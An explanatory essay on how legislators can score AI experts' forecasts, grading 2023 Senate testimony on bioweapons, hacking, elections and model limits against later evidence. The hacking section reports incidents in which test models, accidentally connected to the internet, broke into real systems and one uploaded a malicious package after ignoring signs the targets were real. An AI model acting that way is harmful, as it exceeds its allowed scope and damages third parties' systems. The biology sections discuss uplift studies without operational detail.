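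Scores can also overstate what AI can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when an automatic check scored it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the projected horizons from a different index of AI ability, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. But a gap that large matters more to a committee than anything in METR's table, and it concerns the test's validity, which confidence intervals don't measure.

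### Scoring a forecaster

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events that she calls 80% likely will happen. The usual way to score yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

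$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who admits ignorance by answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above that did worse.

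Exaggeration worsens a witness's score. If she gives each event an 80% chance and 80% of them happen, her average is 0.16. If she had said 99% each time to impress the committee, it would have been about 0.20. Forecasters also score better when they distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose that five of ten capabilities arrive on time. A forecaster who says 50% for all ten is perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.25 and gives lawmakers no help in judging which capabilities are more likely to arrive. Another says 80% for five of them, four of which arrive, and 20% for the other five, one of which arrives. She is just as well calibrated but scores 0.16.

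Two real forecasts concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts on LessWrong, records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of them in 2025. None did, so that forecast scores 0.36. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) admits to having given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. Todd reports that AI seems to have done so in September 2026. If it did, Todd's forecast scores 0.86. One forecast each is far too little evidence to rank McLau and Todd.

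### What a record does to a warning

Even if a witness gives no probabilities, a committee can learn from her record by counting how many of the capabilities she warned about arrived and how many did not.

Suppose that experience suggests one in five of the capabilities lawmakers worry about will arrive within the period in question. Out of 100 such capabilities, 20 arrive and 80 do not. A witness who warns in 80% of the cases where the capability arrives and 40% of those where it does not will give 16 warnings that come true and 32 that don't. Her warnings are right 16 times out of 48, so hearing one should raise a committee's estimate from 20% to 33%. Other records would give different results:

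| Record | Warns when the capability arrives | Warns when it does not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly selective | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| Very selective | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 20% | (never happens) |

A witness who always warns of danger can truthfully say that she predicted every danger that came. But her warning should not change a committee's estimate of the danger, because she would have given it whether or not the danger was real. The same is true of a witness who always says there is nothing to worry about. Either may still have good arguments or new test results, which the committee can judge on their merits.

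One correct prediction is not enough to judge a witness by, because a committee also needs to know what else she predicted. Her false alarms are harder to find, since people seldom look up warnings about things that never happened.

### How forecasters have done

The best-known evidence on expert forecasting comes from politics. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then spent about two decades collecting more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made a living from political and economic analysis, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He typically asked them to divide the probability among three outcomes, such as more of something, less of it, or no change.

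On average, the political experts did only a little better than giving each outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Events they called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. Those most in demand from the media tended to be less accurate, which should worry committees, since they like to invite famous people. But AI may be easier to forecast than politics, at least in the short run, because much of it follows measurable trends.

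The AI Digest, a website, tested this at the end of 2024 by asking 421 people to forecast what AI would do by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the answers. Most of the forecasters found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Many were junior AI professionals, and half of all the forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
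|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
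| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but did much worse on revenue and public opinion. The revenue question gave an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that the typical forecast would still have been far too low with the correct one. Forecasters who expected human-level AI soon were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

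Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much about forecasting accuracy, but they are closer to what legislators ask about than the benchmark questions.

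The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Every year it makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous ones. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The report's staff do the grading, which matters a lot for 2025, when they counted two hits, five partials and three misses. That year's score is 20% with no credit for partials and 45% with half credit.

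A 48% hit rate is not necessarily bad, because many of the predictions were about unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing. But the report gave no probabilities, so nobody can say whether its staff were overconfident. The staff found that their misses were mostly about timing. For example, in 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. That did not happen, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of the trade war.

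Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a similar record over a longer period. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote an essay predicting what would happen each year up to 2026. Collier (2026) reviewed the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted $100 million training runs, AI assistants that use a computer and browse the web, and the American fight to restrict China's access to chips, though he expected that fight two years later than it happened. He was wrong that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and that AI propaganda would help split the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives. He thought some of his predictions about chip factories were too imprecise to judge.

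This is an impressive record for a five-year forecast, though it comes from a friendly interview, and Collier might not have revisited the essay if its predictions had failed. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

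Todd's October 2026 review covers more kinds of forecaster, over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, and they reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected a time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and they had reached $100 billion by July.

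Company leaders erred in the other direction. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months, and calls their forecasts only a little too optimistic. That is generous, because eighteen months is three times six. But the difference may not matter much to a legislator drafting a law that will take two years to pass. An expert who expects the same capability in 2040 could do more harm.

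A noisy measurement can mislead even a good forecaster. Cotra came third among the 421 respondents in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she forecast on the Planned Obsolescence blog that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. A few weeks later METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, and she decided her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, which is closer to her first forecast. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, but it suggests that she revised too far after one uncertain result.

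Her calculations also show how much a forecast depends on which years' trend the forecaster extends. Starting from the same five hours, she got 16 hours by the end of 2026 using the trend since 2019, 43 using the trend since 2024, and 54 using the trend in 2025 alone.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Committees could test their experts instead of waiting for a record to build up. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, known as the classical model, at Delft University of Technology, and engineers have used it to estimate risks from nuclear plants and volcanoes. Along with the question that matters, the organisers ask each expert "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts don't know.

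For every question, the expert gives three numbers: a low one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The true answer should therefore fall between the low and high numbers about nine times in ten. To score calibration, the organisers calculate how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to do as badly as this one did. If the range contains the answer for only four of ten seed questions, that probability is about one in 7,000. They also score informativeness, which is how narrow the ranges are, because an expert could capture every answer by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is calibration multiplied by informativeness, and it drops to zero if calibration is too poor. The organisers use these weights to combine the experts' answers to the real question.

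Researchers have disagreed about how much the weighting helps. Robert Clemen tested it in 2008 on seed questions he had left out when setting the weights, and found that it did not consistently beat a simple average. Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a larger test in 2017 and found that the weighting usually beat the average.

AI suits the method in one respect, because the field produces many results in a few months. METR or the UK AI Security Institute could ask witnesses to estimate scores it has measured but not yet published. The organisers would have to leave out questions about a witness's own company. The Government Accountability Office could run the exercise for several committees at once, so nobody would have to embarrass a witness at a hearing.

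This method works only if the seed questions resemble the real one. The AI Digest's forecasters predicted benchmark results well and revenue badly, so a high score on one subject is weak evidence of skill on the other. Seed questions about next quarter's test results could help a committee decide whose forecast of next year's models to trust. Good seed questions about the chance of a biological attack are hard to devise, and the method would probably make those estimates look more precise than they are.

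### A scale for past testimony

Most testimony contains no probabilities, so staff cannot calculate a Brier score for it. They can still sort each statement into one of six groups:

| Score | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held up | Events matched the statement closely in timing and size | The survey's median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath |
| Early | The event came after the witness's date | *AI 2027*'s measurable predictions, at about three-quarters of the forecast pace |
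| Late | The event came well before the witness expected it | Todd's forecast for FrontierMath |
| Failed | The date passed and the event did not happen | Kokotajlo's split internet |
| Still open | The date has not come | Todd's forecast that 12% of work tasks will be AI-assisted by 2027 |
| Cannot be scored | The statement had no date or threshold, or depended on a condition that never came about | Some of Kokotajlo's predictions about chip factories |

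Scoring needs a rule that separates early forecasts from failed ones, because otherwise any failed forecast could be called early. One reasonable rule is to allow the same length of time again. If a witness said in 2023 that an event would happen "within two years", the forecast would count as early if the event came after 2025 but by 2027, and as failed if it came later. The State of AI Report's chip prediction would count as failed, because it allowed one year and events may have taken up to four. A forecast past its date counts as failed until the event happens. Claims about what a model can do now have no deadline, so they either held up, failed or cannot be scored.

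Two people should independently score each statement from the transcript, ideally without knowing who made it. They should also report the proportion of statements they could not score. If most of a witness's predictions are too vague to check, even a long career gives lawmakers almost no evidence about his judgement.

### Where records mislead

Most witnesses have made few predictions that anyone can score. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin will get at least four out of five right 19% of the time, so a record of four out of five is only modest evidence of skill. Even with 69 predictions, the State of AI Report's hit rate of 48% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Its staff also break the record down by topic, but they got two out of three right on safety, which is too few predictions to estimate their accuracy on that topic.

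A forecaster's record can also contain less evidence than its length suggests, because many of the forecasts may depend on the same question. Todd attributes many of the misses to one such question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. A forecaster who guessed right about that would have done well on mathematics, coding and time horizons at once, but could be wrong about all three if progress slowed next year.

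An expert's measured error rate also depends on who picks the claims. *2025 in AI predictions* found that people had mostly overestimated what AI would do in 2025, while Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated it over a period that overlaps with that year. Much of the difference probably comes from selection. The first, a LessWrong collection, consists of striking predictions by well-known people, and its compiler warns that those who make them tend to expect a lot from AI. Todd relied largely on panels that answered set questions. A witness's opponents or supporters can pick the predictions that suit them, so staff should score every checkable statement in her past testimony, including the dull ones.

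Forecasts can also change what happens. A company head who says his firm will automate most of its coding within a year can push his engineers to make it true. OpenAI decides its own risk ratings, and the survey's fourth rating question, about persuasion, had no answer because the company dropped the category. If Congress or anyone else responds to a warning by doing what the witness asked, staff should mark the forecast as unscorable. They should use that mark only in such cases, because otherwise any witness could explain away a false alarm by saying the warning worked.

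## Did the warnings to Congress about biology, hacking and elections hold up?

Dario Amodei's warning about biological weapons may be impossible to judge, because AI companies, including his own, later took some of the precautions he had called for. He gave it to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, testifying under oath alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety promises to the White House, but the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, wanted enforceable laws. The witnesses told him that people might misuse AI to make biological weapons, break into computers and deceive voters. Amodei expected the first two dangers within three years, and Blumenthal asked about an election 15 months away, so the period each warning covered had ended by December 2026.

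### One warning in several versions

Amodei filed written testimony and then read out a shorter statement. In both, he claimed that AI could already help "incompletely and unreliably" with making biological weapons, and forecast a "substantial risk" that it would fill in the rest in two to three years. In the written version, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he made the forecast conditional, saying it applied "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left this condition out when he spoke, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript.

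He also made a stronger claim about the danger in person than in writing. He wrote that many more people would have the "technical capability to conduct" a large biological attack, but told lawmakers that AI would enable many more people "to carry out" such attacks.

The claim shifted again during questions. Amodei told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is stronger than saying the risk was substantial. Late in the hearing, he urged Senator Josh Hawley to aim for 2025 and 2026, with "some chance of 2024". He also restored part of the condition by saying things would go badly "if we don't have things in place" to restrain AI.

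Others had already simplified the claim too. Blumenthal presented it as a two-year timeline in his opening remarks. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that Amodei feared this could happen "in as little as two years", and left out the condition. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) was more cautious. It reported that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon, which understated Amodei's claim that it could already help with some steps. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* accurately quoted the spoken sentence, which did not include the condition.

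Amodei had only a few minutes, and shortening a statement is not dishonest. But the condition was the most useful part of the sentence for a legislator, because a law can require safeguards. The condition also changes what the outcome reveals about his judgement. As a made-up example, suppose he put the chance of disaster at 40% if companies added no safeguards and 5% if they did. If no disaster followed, a senator who had heard only the 40% would trust him a little less, while one who had read the condition and knew that companies had added safeguards would learn almost nothing about his judgement.

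This condition could make the warning impossible to refute, like the one in Russell's excluded opinion in the Musk case. Here, though, safeguards mostly limit a model's answers, so testers can switch them off and find out how much the model could have helped.

### Had AI filled in the missing pieces?

Amodei based his claim about the systems of 2023 on six months of work with biosecurity experts. He described that work to senators only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered to brief them privately on the rest. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) cited public evidence from an experiment in which chatbots gave students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alarming answers within an hour. The quoted passage did not compare these students with others who had only a search engine, so it could not show how much the chatbots had added. Later studies found that models two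 years newer still made serious mistakes. Amodei's description, "incompletely and unreliably", therefore held up, although such cautious wording would have been hard to refute.

Amodei's forecast is harder to judge because "all the missing pieces" is ambiguous. He had described the pieces as knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks, which makes the forecast about whether models can supply that knowledge. But a senator might reasonably have taken the phrase to mean everything a novice lacks, including laboratory skill.

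He was mostly right about knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, cite a 2025 test in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at solving practical problems in their field. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) They also ran an uplift study with 57 novices. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest.

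Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had attempted four of the eight sets without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and participants knew whether they were in the AI group, which may have affected how hard they tried. The ratio also doesn't show how often people were right. Novices who improved from 5% to 21% would have about the same ratio as novices who improved from 20% to 83%.

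The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes a benchmark that AI companies use, reports that the leading models, working alone, match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with software. In a separate check, a laboratory robot assembled DNA using instructions written by a model, which suggests that machines may eventually supply some of the manual skill that novices lack.

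### What happened in a real laboratory

The best evidence about laboratory skill points the other way. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

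Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

Biology experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. They overestimated how many novices would succeed in both groups and how much AI would help. The participants' own impressions were no more reliable. By the eighth week, people with AI had become less convinced that it was helping, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

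This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people finished that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Several of their other results favour AI:

- A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
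- 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner.
- Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI got in the way, to 2.62.

The researchers did the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had specified in advance. The trial was also easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. But it may have been harder in that a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and get better at using the models.

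The result may also be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), a paper for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The models frequently gave wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding participants back. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial today might well find a larger effect.

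Trials of novices could also underestimate how much AI helps the people most able to use it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the laboratory evidence as mixed and suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

### Trials by the companies themselves

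Developers run their own trials before releasing models. Zhang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models made people notably better at working out how to acquire biological weapons. That result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections. But uplift studies before Zhang and colleagues' own had often involved only eight to ten people. A group that small may be enough to justify a precaution, though it is too small for a committee to judge how large the effect is.

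A more recent company trial shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, another AI model, to find out whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger. Reflection acknowledges that the experiment covered one virus, involved no laboratory work and was too small to produce a statistically significant result.

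A company deciding whether to release a model can reasonably compare it with the previous best one. But that comparison does not show a senator how much AI helps over having no AI at all. If developers make only that comparison, every step can look small while the total keeps growing. A witness who says that a model provides "no significant uplift" should therefore say what the testers compared it with.

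### Did safeguards prevent the danger?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with guardrails, and two months later OpenAI added similar ones to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web.

It is less clear how well such protections work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. But only 11% used Claude Opus 4, so the figure mostly reflects the weaker protections on other models.

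In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking several scientists who, it said, had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). In *Anthropic report*, a doctor's commentary, Gounder (2026) counts five cases and points out that no law required the company to act. Research that could support a weapon is not proof that anyone meant to build one. The cases also involved trained scientists, while Amodei had warned mainly about people who lacked expertise. They are evidence that a company can catch some worrying uses of its models, but nobody outside can tell how many it missed.

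Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a developer running its own model can watch how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do. The developer can do none of these things once it has released the model for others to run. So the condition in his written testimony was met for some models but not for others.

Nobody had publicly reported a large-scale biological attack carried out with AI's help by December 2026. How the warning scores depends on which version a committee uses:

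| Version | What it forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's written testimony | A substantial risk in two to three years, unless developers added safeguards | Cannot be scored for attacks, because leading developers added safeguards |
| Amodei's opening statement | The same risk, with no condition | Held up for knowledge, failed so far for laboratory skill |
| Blumenthal's opening remarks | The most severe biological dangers within two years, perhaps sooner | Failed |
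| IBJ's report | AI "could" help create biological weapons in as little as two years | Cannot be scored, because of "could" |

The score for the opening statement treats "substantial risk" as a prediction that the event would happen, which is a little harsh because the phrase states a probability. The score for laboratory skill would change to "early" if a good trial showed a large gain by July 2029. A sentence that gave separate probabilities for knowledge and laboratory skill would have been much easier to judge and would have taken no longer to read aloud.

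### Hacking

The witnesses spent much less time on hacking than on biology, and offered less evidence for the danger. Amodei listed cybersecurity among four fields in which people might misuse AI "on a grand scale" within two to three years. But Anthropic's study had covered only biology, and he wrote that the company only suspected similar misuse was possible elsewhere. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) warned that AI would let many more non-experts launch attacks, and that it could design computer viruses able to defeat existing defences. At the hearing he added that attackers using publicly released models would need little expertise or computing power.

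Much of this has proved correct. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models, which is close to what Bengio described.

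The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. Bengio was right that more people would be able to attack, but on this evidence his warning about viruses that defeat current defences had not come true. It cannot count as a failed forecast, because his testimony gave no date.

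Amodei's three years ran out in July 2026, two months before the rise that the agency reported, but serious misuse had begun earlier. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Amodei never defined "grand scale", but his timing was about as good as anyone could ask of a three-year forecast, so I judge that it held up. He had six months of research on laboratory biology and only a suspicion about hacking, yet he did better on hacking. One likely reason is that hacking takes place entirely on a computer, where AI can do it directly.

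Developers have also disclosed incidents in which their models got into real systems without anyone intending it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic reported four such cases during cybersecurity tests, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored signs that the targets were real.

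At the 2023 hearing, Russell asked for a law requiring a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers. Amodei said the risks from truly autonomous systems were slightly further off than the biological ones, but perhaps not "a whole lot more". The four incidents came almost exactly three years later, so both men had reason to raise the subject. The incidents only partly confirm their fears, because the testers had asked the models to hack. The models attacked the wrong targets, which is less alarming than deciding to attack without being asked, though the difference might not matter to the owners of the systems.

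### The 2024 election

Blumenthal asked each witness about immediate threats to the 2024 election, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. Amodei named misinformation, propaganda and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of people). Bengio worried that someone could cheaply adapt a publicly released model to act as an online troll. Russell was most concerned about foreign influence campaigns. He said an AI system could read everything a person had ever published and write disinformation specifically for that person, and could do this "for a million people before lunch". He thought this would have a far greater effect than broadcasting one falsehood to everybody.

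None of the witnesses gave a probability or predicted that AI would change the result. Blumenthal had asked what the threats were, and they listed some. When he later summed up their comments on elections, he included interference with vote counts, which he had mentioned in his question but no witness had discussed in reply. A senator who relied on his summary would have thought the experts had warned about it.

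Political deepfakes did appear. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant behind it $6 million. Amodei had described this kind of deception, and Senator Amy Klobuchar had warned about fake candidates at the same hearing.

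But there is little sign that such fakes had much influence. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024), examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that year. Half were not meant to deceive anyone. The people behind the rest could have made similar material cheaply without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan were already sceptical of warnings about AI, but their method is simple enough for others to repeat.

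Their study is weakest on the threat that worried Russell most, false messages tailored to individual readers. They used a journalists' collection of cases that had attracted attention, so they could have missed a few thousand tailored messages in a close state. The evidence counts against the idea that visible deepfakes swung the election, but it cannot rule out less visible influence.

### Can AI change voters' minds?

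Experiments published since then have measured how persuasive AI can be. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the presidential candidates, roughly two months before the 2024 election. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Donald Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, around four times the effect measured for political advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. A chatbot that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about 10 points.

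The capability that the witnesses feared therefore existed before the election. This doesn't establish the harm, though, because these participants had agreed to hold a political conversation with a machine. Most voters have no reason to do that, and an influence campaign would have to get their attention first. There was a similar gap in biology, where novices did far better on a computer than in a laboratory.

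Russell's specific claim that tailored messages work far better has held up less well. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it in how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which supports the witnesses' broader worry about misinformation.

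Russell was therefore right that AI could conduct a persuasive campaign one person at a time, but probably wrong about why it would work. Restricting access to personal data would be a good defence if the main danger were tailoring messages to each person. If the danger lies in how developers train and instruct the models, such a law would protect privacy but do little to stop the persuasion.

Finding out whether AI changed any votes in 2024 would take data from the platforms that carried the messages, and Russell told Klobuchar that such data are hard to get. His group had spent three years negotiating an agreement with a large social media company, which pulled out at the end. An official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development told him that he was about the tenth person to report the same experience. Klobuchar was supporting a bill to make platforms share data with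 researchers. Without that data, a committee can establish what AI can do to voters but has to guess how often anyone uses it that way.

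## Did the predictions about human-level AI, jobs and the limits of language models hold up?

In May 2023, Gary Marcus told a Senate subcommittee that AI able to match people at nearly everything might be fifty years away. Ten weeks later, Yoshua Bengio told the same subcommittee that it might take as little as five. Neither period has ended, so nobody can say yet who was closer. But witnesses at these hearings and later ones made other claims about what language models could not do, how fast AI was improving and how it would affect jobs, and some of those can now be checked.

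### What language models could not do in 2023

Marcus testified on 16 May 2023, at the first of the subcommittee's hearings on AI, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. All three were under oath. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and spoken in a voice that software had cloned from his floor speeches.

Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and one of the best-known critics of language models, blamed many of the risks on the "inherent unreliability" of current systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Senator Amy Klobuchar said her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet telling voters where to go if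 there were long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and it gave a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street.

Marcus's description of the 2023 models held up, and later models have the same problem. In October 2026, a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026).

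Marcus's account of his own record deserves more caution. He told senators that before GPT-4 came out, he had written an essay predicting that it would make things up and would struggle to reason about physical objects and people. He was right at least that it would make things up, but no senator asked which of his predictions had failed.

On reliability, Altman (2023) wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that GPT-4 was 40% more likely to produce factual content than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. He also acknowledged that its answers could be wrong and that reducing errors was still a research problem. Like the ratio in the study of novices and biology problems, the 40% does not show how often the answers were right.

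According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on questions the company had written to make models fail. A 19-point gain is a 40% gain only if the score rose from about 48% to about 67%, so GPT-4 still got roughly a third of these questions wrong. That error rate would have been more useful to a senator, although the questions were harder than ordinary ones. The claim cannot be scored because OpenAI wrote the questions and ran the test itself, so outsiders could not repeat it.

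Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, made the broadest claim about limits when he testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023. He wrote in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) that language models had "limited abilities to reason" and that even the most powerful AI systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence". He pointed out that a child can easily learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, while no AI system had reached the level of a domestic robot.

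The committee's chair, Mark Warner, had said he was eager to hear where AI fell short of the "loftiest claims" about it, and that he and LeCun had discussed this. But LeCun skipped the passage on reasoning in his spoken statement. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2024) shows that he went straight from what the models could do to the opportunities they offered, which made the models sound better. Amodei had similarly dropped a condition from his biology warning two months earlier, which made the danger sound greater.

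He was blunter outside Congress. Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?* reports that he told a university audience that the leading models were far from being able to "reason and plan" as people and other animals do.

LeCun's written claim was entirely in the present tense, and it was accurate in September 2023, but it soon went out of date. A year later, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* judges that on some benchmarks these were as big an advance as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

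A senator who still relied on LeCun's phrase "limited abilities to reason" in 2026 would have been badly misled, even though LeCun had not made a forecast. His dishwasher example is different because it depends on a robot's ability to see and handle objects. A model's skill at mathematics is weak evidence of that ability, just as skill at biology questions was weak evidence of skill in a laboratory.

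### How fast the inputs grew

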